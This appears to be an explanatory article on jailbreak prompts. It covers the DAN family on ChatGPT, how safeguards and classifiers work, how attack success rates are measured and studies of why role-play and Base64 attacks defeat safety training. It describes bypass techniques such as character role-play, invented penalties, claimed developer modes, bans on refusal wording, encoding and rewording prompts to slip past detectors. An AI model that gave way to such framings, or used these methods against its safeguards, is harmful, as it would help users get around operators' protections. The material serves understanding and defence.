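# Jailbreak prompts and the security of chatbot safeguards

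## What a chatbot's safeguards are and what a jailbreak prompt does

A jailbreak prompt is text that a user writes to make a chatbot answer a request its safeguards would otherwise block. The German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk traces the term to people who removed a manufacturer's restrictions from their own devices, above all Apple's, to install software from outside Apple's store. A chatbot's user installs nothing and relies on wording, because some wordings get an answer where others get a refusal. With DAN ("Do Anything Now"), an early family of such prompts, users asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to speak as a character without rules. The technology journalist Eva Wolfangel told Deutschlandfunk that people have now cracked every existing chatbot.

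The route a request takes helps explain why wording alone can be enough to get past a chatbot's safeguards. For example, a user might ask a company's chatbot to write an e-mail that looks like it came from a bank and collects passwords.

### The route of a request

Before the model reads the user's request, software puts the system prompt in front of it. The system prompt contains the developer's instructions, which the user normally does not see. They cover what the chatbot is for, what tone it should take and often what it should decline. *Messages and Special Tokens*, a lesson from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, explains that the separate turns in a chat window are an abstraction of the interface and that the software joins all the messages into a single prompt. That prompt is one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.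 If the developer wrote a line against helping with fraud, that line appears in the same sequence as the request for the bank e-mail, a little before it.

Special tokens mark where each message begins and whose it is. They work because the model saw them in training. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* notes that Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model but expect different tokens, and that either would perform far worse with the wrong ones. OpenAI documents a more elaborate format for its gpt-oss models, in which every message has one of five roles, ranked by authority in case of conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. What most people call the system prompt goes in the developer message. The model follows this ranking only as far as its training makes it do so, unlike an operating system's permissions, which a program enforces by checking each action against a list.

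Then the model produces its answer, one token after another. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so a refusal is the likely continuation after a request for a phishing e-mail, but the model contains no rule that blocks the word "phishing". In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts language models with databases. A database engine treats commands and stored data differently, and a programmer can write a query so that nothing a visitor enters will ever run as a command. A language model has no such separation and only predicts the next token from the text so far. Wolfangel made much the same point to Deutschlandfunk, saying that the maker's rules and the user's input are both text, and the chatbot must weigh each time which of them matters more.

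Learned refusal can also be uneven in ways a rule would not be. The gpt-oss models write out their reasoning in a separate channel before the final answer. OpenAI warns developers not to show that channel to users, because the company did not train the reasoning to the same safety standards as the answer.

Many services add classifiers, separate models that check the request or the answer and can block either. A classifier might stop the request for the bank e-mail before the chatbot sees it, or cut off the e-mail as it appears. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It combines classifiers with probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. The team also monitored its classifiers on real traffic. However, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cautions that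 attackers can fool detection systems too, and that these systems may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

In the last layer, operators log what users send and what the chatbot replies, and staff or software review the logs afterwards. This may be too late to stop the bank e-mail, but the operator can still ban the account and fix the gap in the safeguards. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, including the model's full input and output if necessary, because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack and the early failures can reveal it.

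The system prompt consists of instructions, refusal is learned behaviour, and classifiers and logs are separate systems. A written instruction works only if the model has learned to follow such instructions. Both the instructions and the learned behaviour are exposed to the attacker's text, which the model processes in the same sequence as the system prompt. A classifier at least adds a second obstacle for the attacker. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from the software-security foundation OWASP, recommends an independent check on the output over instructions in the system prompt. It also recommends enforcing critical controls, such as who may see which account, outside the language model, in ordinary code that gives the same result every time and that an auditor can inspect.

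### Three ways to misuse a bookshop's chatbot

A bookshop might use a chatbot to recommend novels. In the system prompt, the shop tells the chatbot never to reveal an ending and to offer a certain voucher code only to customers whose parcels arrived damaged.

A customer asks a chatbot who the murderer is, and the chatbot declines to answer. The customer then puts the question inside a short story, and the chatbot names the murderer. The story was a jailbreak prompt, written by the user, that produced an answer the safeguards would otherwise have blocked.

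Another customer asks about a new thriller, and the bot opens the publisher's web page to find an answer. Somebody has hidden an instruction on that page for any chatbot to recommend this thriller above all others, and the bot follows it. This is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow instructions other than those of the application's developer or user. The customer did nothing wrong and is the victim of the attack.

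A third customer gets the bot to print the text the shop placed before the conversation, including the voucher code. This is a system-prompt leak, the disclosure of a system prompt the developer wanted to keep hidden. Causing a leak can take little skill. According to NIST, researchers using a small, fixed set of queries extracted more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

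OWASP says nobody should treat a system prompt as a secret, because people who use an application can work out most of its rules from its replies. A customer who has asked for three endings and been refused each time can infer the rule about endings. The voucher code is different because it has value on its own, and the shop's mistake was to store it in the system prompt.

Jailbreaking, prompt leaking and prompt injection overlap in practice. If a shop told its bot to keep its instructions secret, a prompt that makes the bot print them is a jailbreak prompt, and the result is a leak. Someone who hides a command in a web page can use jailbreak wording to get the bot to obey it, a combination that NIST describes. A single hidden line could do all three by using a fictional scenario to make the bot reveal its instructions to whoever is using it.

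People in the field use the terms even more loosely. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, complained that people kept using it for jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes his test, under which injection requires an application to join a developer's trusted text to somebody's untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters in the model itself. By that test, the customer who got the bot to drop the shop's own rule about endings also committed an injection. OWASP defines prompt injection as a user's prompt changing the model's behaviour in unintended ways, which covers practically every jailbreak, and NIST lists defences against jailbreaks under "direct" prompt injection. A published figure for "prompt injection" may therefore include users who attack the chatbot directly.

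### What a success rate counts

Researchers compare jailbreak prompts by attack success rate (ASR), the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. The difficult part is deciding who judges whether an attempt succeeded, and by what rule.

In a hypothetical test with invented figures, a researcher sends a chatbot 100 forbidden questions, each once as it stands and once inside a jailbreak prompt, and judges the answers in two ways.

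| | Did not refuse | Gave a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 20 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| With the jailbreak prompt | 70 of 100 | 15 of 100 |

The prompt has an attack success rate (ASR) of 70% by the lenient rule but only 15% by the strict rule, because most of the answers rambled, changed the subject or stayed too vague to use. The plain row shows that 12 of the questions got a usable answer without a jailbreak, so the prompt added three percentage points to the strict rate.

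*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that earlier automated judges, many of which only checked whether the chatbot refused, significantly overstated jailbreak success compared with human judges. It proposed scoring how useful the answer is instead. A refusal scores zero. Any other answer gets a mark from 1 to 5 for specificity (*s*) and another for convincingness (*c*), which combine as (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8 to give a score between 0 and 1. An answer with marks of 4 and 3 scores 0.625.

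In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the answers with three judging procedures. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0%, the highest of the eight, under a procedure that searched for refusal phrases, but 2.7%, the lowest, under one that applied the StrongREJECT criteria and counted scores above 0.5 as successes. The researchers then read 50 of the answers from one model, Vicuna-7B, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

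The translation attack worked less well than simply asking. Under the stricter judge, Vicuna gave usable answers to 12 of the 50 plain requests, but to only 3 after translation. Persuasive rewordings raised the count to all 50 under the same judge, so jailbreaks are not an artefact of bad measurement. But another judge passed only 9 of those 50, and the study has no independent human labels to settle which was right. The researchers also do not claim that the differences are statistically significant. The study is good evidence about measurement, but weak evidence about how well a large commercial chatbot resists attack today.

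A baseline success rate can also be misleading if the questions are harmless. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark by Chu and colleagues in which requests without a jailbreak prompt succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. Several of the supposedly forbidden questions were harmless, including one that asked for tips on dating apps.

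Judges also make mistakes, and the size of the resulting error depends on whose answers they read. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The rate one should expect to see is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose two chatbots both fail half the time. On the first chatbot's answers, the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, so it reports an attack success rate of 60%. On the second chatbot's answers, those rates are 76% and 16%, so it reports 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, and the second chatbot looks safer only because the judge responds differently to its style.

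### One try or a hundred

Nguyen and colleagues point out that published success rates commonly count a request as a success if any one of several tries works, so many of these rates do not strictly measure successes per attempt. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A prompt with a 1% chance of working on each try therefore has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries, even though the prompt itself has not improved.

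The number of answers allowed per request can outweigh the effect of the jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack and 31% for a rival, because the rival was allowed only one answer per request while Huang's attack was allowed 392. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak techniques in the Chu benchmark had reached 88% on that model, under a slightly different judge.

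Nguyen and colleagues saw the same effect at an ordinary randomness setting. When they asked a related Llama 2 model each of their 50 requests once, it gave no successful answers. When they asked each one 100 times, half the requests produced an answer that the stricter judge passed. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain, because some of the answers were incoherent and the most lenient judge passed all 50 requests. Still, a single refusal is poor evidence that the model will keep refusing the same request.

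### How wide the opening is, and for whom

Even a carefully measured attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show how broadly a jailbreak works. Ten successes in 100 questions might mean that a technique always works on one topic in ten, or that it occasionally works on every topic. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests, while a narrow jailbreak unblocks only a specific one. Universal jailbreaks are more serious because an attacker can move to another forbidden subject without finding a new technique, and they are the kind Anthropic built its classifiers to stop. Anthropic relied on this distinction in a June 2026 statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that called a reported bypass of its model Claude Fable 5 "narrow, non-universal".

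A reported success rate should also come with a description of the attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to state a threat model: what counts as success, which requests the attacker cares about, and what the attacker has to work with. For jailbreak prompts, the attacker is usually assumed to have ordinary chat access and be able to try again, but not to be able to inspect the model's internal numbers, change its randomness setting or edit the system prompt. Some attacks in the research literature need more, such as a copy of the model on which to compute a disruptive string of characters, although strings found on one model sometimes work on another.

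Repeated tries hurt the defender more than any other part of this assumption. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, argued that a filter that stops 99% of attacks gets a failing grade in application security, because an attacker keeps going until something works. He was discussing prompt injection, but the same arithmetic applies to jailbreaks. Repeated tries are riskier for the attacker where an operator reads its logs, and NIST lists bans and query caps among the available defences. Cutting off the account after ten tries lowers that one-in-a-hundred prompt's chance of success from 60% to a little under 10%, at least until the attacker opens another account.

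## The DAN prompts on ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Reddit users were sharing prompts that made it speak as DAN. Accounts differ on who started this. Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet trends, credits the first prompt, dated 15 December, to a user called Seabout. Business Insider names walkerspider, an electrical engineering student. He told the outlet that others were making deliberately "evil" versions of ChatGPT and that he meant his to be neutral. He thought the restrictions were also blocking things they probably should not have.

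The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) gives an early example of the DAN prompt's effect. When asked for its view of Adolf Hitler, ChatGPT normally replied that it had no personal opinions or cited its rules against hate speech. In the role of DAN, it gave an opinion that began by describing Hitler as a product of his time and society.

### From a character to penalties to special modes

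The first DAN prompts described a character free of OpenAI's rules, asked ChatGPT to answer as that character, and repeated several times that the rules did not apply. According to the technology site Futurism, a Reddit user called SessionGloomy found that ChatGPT would sometimes drop the character and refuse if a request was too obvious.

SessionGloomy responded in version 5.0 by inventing a penalty. The character had a stock of points and lost some each time it refused. No software kept score, so the penalty was only more text for the model to continue, in a story where refusal was punished.

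Later prompts told ChatGPT that it was running in a developer mode, and that it could not know about this mode because its training data was too old. Some also required it to make up an answer whenever it had none.

By February 2023 a website called JailbreakChat was devoted to the prompts, and visitors voted on which ones worked. Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, founded the site. Fortune (2023) wrote that he saw ChatGPT's refusals as puzzles to solve.

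Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, took 78 prompts from that site and tested them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They wrote 40 questions, five for each of eight uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited, and tried every question with every prompt five times on each model. They judged the 31,200 answers by hand. The queries cost about $400. All but two of the 78 prompts relied on pretence, usually by asking the model to play a character.

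For four versions of DAN, they reported how many of 200 tries succeeded. The last column below excludes political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, because ChatGPT answered every question on those two topics under every prompt. Those answers account for 50 of each version's successes but don't measure DAN's effect.

| Version | Listed creation date | Successes in 200 tries | Successes in 150 tries on restricted topics |
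|---|---|---|---|
| DAN 5.0 | 25 February 2023 | 93 | 43 |
| DAN 7.0 | 25 February 2023 | 196 | 146 |
| DAN 8.6 | 25 February 2023 | 197 | 147 |
| DAN 9.0 | 6 March 2023 | 200 | 150 |

Liu and colleagues tested all four versions in the same experiment, in spring 2023, so the rising scores in the table don't necessarily show steady improvement. They attribute DAN 5.0's low score to OpenAI's efforts to block older versions. Its 29% on restricted topics is therefore its success rate after the blocking, and it may have done much better when it was new. The dates are little help, because three versions share one. They probably record when JailbreakChat listed the prompts, rather than when somebody wrote them.

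It is also unclear how much the claimed special modes contributed, because only two prompts invoked an administrator's mode and many prompts combined several techniques. Prompts with the administrator's mode succeeded in 85.0% of tries, slightly less than the 87.4% for prompts with a role-play character.

### How the prompts spread

JailbreakChat was one of many sources of jailbreak prompts. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Their 14 sources were three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They counted 1,405 of the prompts, or 9.3%, as jailbreak prompts, relying mainly on tags that users had attached.

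Of the 7,308 accounts that had shared prompts, 803 had shared at least one jailbreak prompt, and 632 of those had done so only once. The people behind 28 accounts kept working on jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine per account. The most active, a Discord user, shared 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

The figure of 1,405 depends on what counts as a jailbreak. Shen and colleagues had three people label a sample of 400 prompts, and the three agreed almost perfectly. But when Piet, Chow and colleagues reused the data to train a detector in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (2025), they kept only about 900 of the 2,674 distinct entries marked as jailbreaks (more than in Shen's paper, so presumably from a different release). They discarded 1,036 as role-play stories written to get explicit content, which nobody could reuse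 for other forbidden requests. Some of the other rejects were harmless or contained no jailbreak. However, Piet and colleagues wanted only universal jailbreaks, and a prompt that unblocks a single kind of request is still a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. The 1,405 is best read as the number of prompts that users presented as jailbreaks.

Shen and colleagues sorted these prompts into families using the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Two copies of a DAN prompt that differ only in the character's name are a few edits apart, while two prompts written independently may be hundreds apart. The researchers turned this distance into a similarity score for every pair of prompts and linked the pairs that scored above 0.5, which produced about 4,500 links out of nearly a million pairs.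 They then used a standard algorithm to divide the network into groups with many links inside them and few between them.

The result was 131 groups of similar texts, which the paper calls "communities". This is not the number of techniques in use, because the same trick in different words would fall into two groups.

Nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts. On average, about two accounts shared the prompts in each of these small groups, over 42 days. The 11 larger groups averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that users shared and adapted the prompts that worked and let the others disappear.

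The original DAN and its close variants formed the earliest and most widespread group. The group's first prompt in the collection dates from 8 January 2023, some weeks after the posts that the press described. The collection's prompts from the largest ChatGPT forum begin only in February, so the collection probably lacks the earliest DAN prompts. The group's last prompt appeared in October 2023, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI's repeated patching had made these prompts useless by then.

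A second large group combined the claimed developer mode with orders to ignore earlier instructions and make up missing answers. Its prompts averaged 934 tokens, against 426 for the original DAN group. Across the prompts that the researchers tested, length correlated only weakly with success, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Other groups made the model give a normal answer followed by its opposite, required swearing in every sentence, or set the conversation in an invented world.

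New prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites 23 days later on average. One group of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, because its users asked each other to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. From September 2023, websites supplied more than three quarters of the jailbreak prompts in the collection. On sites such as FlowGPT, users began to offer a jailbreak prompt and a model together as a ready-made service, so newcomers no longer had to follow the forums or copy the text.

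### What 107,250 answers showed

Shen and colleagues then tested how well the prompts worked. They took 13 topics from OpenAI's usage policy, from malware to unlicensed legal advice, and had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each, which they reviewed by hand. From each of the 11 large groups they chose five prompts: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. They put every question into every prompt and repeated each combination five times:

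13 topics × 30 questions × 5 repeats × 11 groups × 5 prompts = 107,250.

The paper's set of 107,250 samples contains only 390 different questions. Each of the 55 prompts was tried 1,950 times on each model. A try counted as a success only if the model answered the question, which is a stricter test than checking whether it refused. For example, if the question was how to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and the model only explained what a botnet is, the try failed.

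On GPT-3.5, the 55 prompts had a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 68.5%, and 15 of them exceeded 95%. The paper gives the most effective prompt's ASR as 99.8% in one place and 99.4% in another. The higher figure seems to be an average of the best result on each topic.

The same questions without any jailbreak prompt succeeded 41.0% of the time, so the average prompt added 27.5 percentage points. That difference is an average across six topics on which GPT-3.5 refused most plain questions and seven on which it often answered them.

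| Topics on GPT-3.5 | Asked plainly | With a jailbreak prompt (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud, privacy | 8.8% | 59.7% |
| Economic harm, pornography, lobbying, legal, financial and health advice, government decisions | 68.7% | 76.2% |
| All 13 topics | 41.0% | 68.5% |

Jailbreak prompts added about 51 percentage points where the safeguards worked, and raised the rate for fraud from 0.7% to 63.2%. They added 7.5 points where the safeguards barely existed. The 68.5% therefore includes many answers that could be obtained without a jailbreak, but the 27.5-point gain understates the prompts' effect on the safeguards that were in place.

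On some topics, jailbreak prompts worked less well than plain questions. Plain questions about political lobbying succeeded 96.7% of the time, while the same questions inside jailbreak prompts succeeded 89.6% of the time. In one case, GPT-3.5 planned a series of campaign e-mails when asked directly, but refused inside a role-play prompt because writing e-mails was not the character's job.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on GPT-4. It answered 58 of 200 plain questions (29.0%), but 50 of those answers were on the two unrestricted topics. On the other six topics, plain questions succeeded 5.3% of the time, compared with 66.1% for questions with a jailbreak prompt. The two studies differ on whether GPT-4 was safer than GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues' counts give an overall jailbreak success rate of 87.2% for GPT-3.5 and 74.6% for GPT-4 (their text mistakenly gives the first figure for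 GPT-4), whereas Shen and colleagues found 68.5% for both.

Shen and colleagues also tried the prompts on four other models, although most people had written them for ChatGPT. Dolly, a model that Databricks had not trained on human feedback, answered 85.7% of plain questions and 87.0% with a jailbreak prompt. Calling the second figure an attack success rate is misleading, because Dolly already answered most of the questions without a jailbreak. On Google's PaLM 2, an attacker who picked a prompt at random would have raised the rate from 52.8% to only 55.5% on average, but the most effective prompts raised it to 91.0%.

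Popularity was an unreliable guide to how well a prompt worked. The researchers tested 129 prompts from the smaller groups on GPT-3.5 and found a mean success rate of 64.4%, only a little below that of the well-known ones. Sixteen exceeded 95%.

### OpenAI's update and the reworded prompts

OpenAI kept dated versions of GPT-3.5 available, so Shen and colleagues could run the same 55 prompts on versions from March, June and November 2023. The mean success rate was 68.5% in March, 67.1% in June and 10.3% in November. On the November version, about 71% of the prompts succeeded in fewer than one try in ten, and the highest success rate fell from 99.8% to 47.7%.

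Questions asked without a jailbreak prompt succeeded 41.6% of the time in November, about the same as in March, so the model had not become more restrictive about the topics themselves. Adding an average jailbreak prompt now made an answer much less likely. When the researchers put a sum such as one plus one into the prompts that no longer worked, GPT-3.5 refused that too. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak prompts, whatever question they contained.

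A safeguard that relies on recognising known prompts should work less well when their text changes. The researchers translated the prompts into Chinese and back, had a language model rewrite them, and added random typing errors. The best prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to 51.7% with errors in 1% of the words, to 77.8% with errors in 5%, and to 85.7% with errors in 10%. The best result was 60.0% with translation and about 70% with rewriting. Beating the original prompt's rate usually took fewer than ten reworded versions, and four or fewer for the most effective prompts.

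The average prompt recovered much less. Its success rate peaked at 38.8%, with errors in 5% of the words, which was far below the March level and slightly below the rate for plain questions. With errors in 10% of the words, the average fell to 27.9%, perhaps because so many errors spoiled some of the prompts. OpenAI's update thus stopped most people who pasted an old prompt from a forum, but it was much less effective against someone who tried a few variants of one of the best prompts. Some prompts from the smaller groups worked without rewording, and three of them still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November.

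Shen and colleagues also added three external filters to the March version of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's moderation service sorts answers into categories such as violence and harassment. The OpenChatKit moderation model checks the question and the answer together. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails has a second language model check the question before the chatbot receives it. The filters lowered the mean success rate of 68.5% by 9.1, 3.0 and 1.9 percentage points respectively. OpenAI's service lowered the success rate of the most effective prompt by 43.1 points, but that prompt still worked more than half the time. The other two filters lowered its rate by about three points or less. The researchers suspect that the filters' training data was too limited.

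### Detectors that fall behind

A classifier trained on jailbreak prompts can do far better, at least for a while. Piet and colleagues built a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. The harmless requests came from real chatbot users, while most of the jailbreaks were simulated traffic based on 76 prompts from JailbreakChat. For each day, the researchers drew ten prompts according to the site's votes, assuming that novices choose popular prompts and experienced users choose those gaining votes. They then inserted a harmful request into each.

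A classifier was trained on the first month's prompts and left unchanged. Over the following nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, as new prompts replaced the ones it was trained on.

Regular retraining fixed this without people having to label new examples. Each week the classifier labelled the latest requests itself, and the researchers retrained it on those labels. At a setting that wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand, the unchanged classifier missed 4.2% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained one missed 0.3%. Retraining on correct labels worked no better. The method works because jailbreak prompts of this kind change slowly, so last week's classifier still recognises most of this week's prompts. It was much less effective when the first classifier had only one week of human labels instead of a month. At a setting that wrongly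 flagged three harmless requests in a thousand, that classifier missed 2.7% of jailbreaks when retrained on its own labels, 0.2% when retrained on correct labels and 4.5% without retraining.

This approach works poorly against entirely new kinds of jailbreak. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained classifier on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were missing from its training data. Of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

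For such cases they built a second detector that ignores a prompt's style and tests what it does. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, a language model separates the user's request from the text around it. Software then puts ten other harmful requests, each of a different kind, into the same text. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the text is probably a universal jailbreak. This detector caught 51% and 79% of the computer-generated jailbreaks that had worked, but it was less accurate than the classifier on ordinary jailbreak prompts. Because it runs only after a harmful answer, it is better suited to discovering new attacks than to blocking them.

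The low miss rates depend on the assumption that attackers do not know about the detector and do not try to get around it. The rewording test on GPT-3.5 made the opposite assumption. The 0.3% figure is good evidence that a detector can keep up with prompts as they circulate, but it doesn't show how well the detector would work against someone who keeps rewording a prompt until it gets through.

### DAN on the models of 2025 and 2026

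*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, October 2025), a red-teaming study in which people attacked a model to find its weaknesses, reports a 31.8% success rate for DAN. In the study, 48 master's students in Rome had two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model for Italian and English developed at their university. They produced 1,364 conversations, of which 22 used DAN and seven of those succeeded. With so few attempts on one small model, the figure doesn't show that the old prompts still work about a third of the time in general.

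Twenty-two conversations is a small sample. Even if one treats them as independent, seven in 22 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 16% and 53%, by a standard calculation. Most conversations contained several attempts, so the figure isn't a success rate per prompt.

The students used DAN on four tasks, trying to get information that could cause physical harm, information that could cause other harm, a secret word, and parts of the system prompt. DAN worked at least once on each, so at least two of the seven successes leaked the secret word or parts of the system prompt, and at most five produced harmful information. Giarrusso and colleagues rank DAN as the most effective combination of techniques, but only after excluding a task on which 48% of all attacks succeeded. Plain requests succeeded in 7 of 110 conversations, or 6.4%. DAN probably helped against Minerva, but the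 study is too small to determine by how much.

A result from one model is also a poor guide to others. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared 3,212 prompts across twelve models. Only 151 (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on every model. Reliable jailbreaks carried over more often between models built on the same base model than between models built on different ones.

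DAN's results vary just as widely. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested DAN on six models and reported success both on a single try and with repeated tries.

| Model | One try | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 95% |
| Llama 3 | 30.8% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.8% | 33% |
| Llama 2 | 3.2% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.2% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, is the newest of the six, and DAN was practically useless against it. Repeated attempts still succeeded almost every time against Vicuna, an open model from 2023. Vicuna's weakness matters because anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using the old version, while OpenAI can change or withdraw models it runs on its own servers.

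A model that resists DAN can still be vulnerable to other jailbreaks. In the same study, an attack listed as "Adaptive" succeeded on 44% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 with repeated tries, and on 9% of requests to GPT-4o.

*JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell with each newer model, most clearly within one family. DAN, however, succeeded more often on Llama 3 than on Llama 2. According to *JailMeter*, a weaker model can look safer than a stronger one because small models often fail to follow a complicated jailbreak prompt and produce something off topic instead.

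*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared four kinds of attack on two newer models, and counted an attempt as a success only if at least four of five judges considered the result harmful. Fixed templates, which include copied DAN prompts, had the lowest success rate on both models. Single persuasive messages succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5. The most effective attack, an automated search that tries many wordings and develops the promising ones, succeeded in 8.52% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 5.02% on Fable 5.

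These figures are for individual attempts, so an attacker with many tries would have a better chance of succeeding. The next model may also be less resistant. Persuasive messages succeeded in 7.63% of attempts on the later Fable 5.1, about 18 times the rate for Fable 5, though the researchers did not try fixed templates on Fable 5.1.

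## Why role-play prompts defeat safety training: the experiments of 2023 and 2026

In July 2023, while people were still sharing DAN prompts, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) offered an explanation of why such prompts worked in *Jailbroken*. They traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train chatbots, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, and tested the idea by building new attacks that exploited each.

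### Two weaknesses in training

Pretraining teaches a chatbot's model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and later training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims become competing objectives when a prompt leaves the model unable to refuse without disobeying an instruction or producing very unlikely text.

The bookshop's chatbot, for example, declined to name the murderer until the customer put the question inside a short story. A refusal partway through the story would break the instruction to write it. It would also be an unlikely continuation, since few stories in the training data are interrupted by a refusal. Wei and colleagues explain the DAN prompt in the same way. Its long directions for playing the character exploit the model's training to follow instructions. The prompt also has the model open its answers with the character's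 name, and a refusal rarely follows such an opening in ordinary text.

Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore be able to follow a harmful request written in a form that its safety training never covered. The paper's clearest example is Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 learned to read and answer Base64 requests from pretraining, but its safety training probably included none. Ciphers, rare languages and unusual output formats can create the same mismatch.

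### Thirty ways to ask

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming work, the kind the companies had already trained their models to refuse. They presented each request in 30 ways, including the plain request as a control. Four of the 30 were popular role-play prompts from JailbreakChat.

| Form of the request | Success on GPT-4 | Success on Claude v1.3 |
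|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 3% | 0% |
| The popular role-play prompt that worked best on GPT-4 | 75% | 0% |
| Demand for an agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Ban on the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 encoding | 34% | 38% |
| Best combination of several techniques | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The researchers labelled all the answers by hand. They counted any answer that addressed the forbidden request as a success, whatever the answer's quality, so the figures don't measure whether a jailbreak also makes the answers worse.

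To check that the attacks were not tailored to the original 32 requests, the researchers tried the three best on 317 requests they had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

Two of the 30 variants tested this explanation. When the researchers replaced the agreeable opening with a simple greeting, the success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. When they reversed the rules against refusal wording, so that the prompt encouraged apologies and caveats, the rate fell from 25% to zero. The effect therefore depended on what the instructions demanded, and adding just any odd instruction was not enough.

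Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. Three of the four popular prompts never worked on it. The fourth, one of two that claimed a developer mode, worked on 9% of requests, although the paper's text gives a success rate of zero for all role-play attacks. Claude also refused a harmless question inside the role-play prompts, much as GPT-3.5 later refused simple sums inside old jailbreaks. Its resistance did not extend to the other techniques, and some version of each of the 32 requests worked.

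### The argument that scale will not help

GPT-4 was larger and more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it resisted role-play somewhat better. The same role-play prompt succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and 97% of those to GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 was more vulnerable to requests encoded in Base64. It gave forbidden answers to 34% of them, while GPT-3.5 did so for only 3%, mostly because it could not decode them.

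Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models alone would not close the gap. Competing objectives come from what training rewards, so a larger model trained on the same objective would still have them. For example, InstructGPT, the earlier OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 built on, was penalized for drifting too far from its pretrained version, so its safety training had to balance refusals against ordinary text prediction. Mismatched generalization could get worse as models grow, because each new capability adds a kind of input that safety training has to cover.

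"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) argues that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which it calls "safety-capability parity". For instance, a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it.

The argument is only about scale, so it is hard to test against later models. Copied templates did poorly on Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in 2026, but by then Anthropic had changed much more than the size of its models. These results are consistent with the argument but are not strong evidence for it.

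### Persona, scenario and closing instruction

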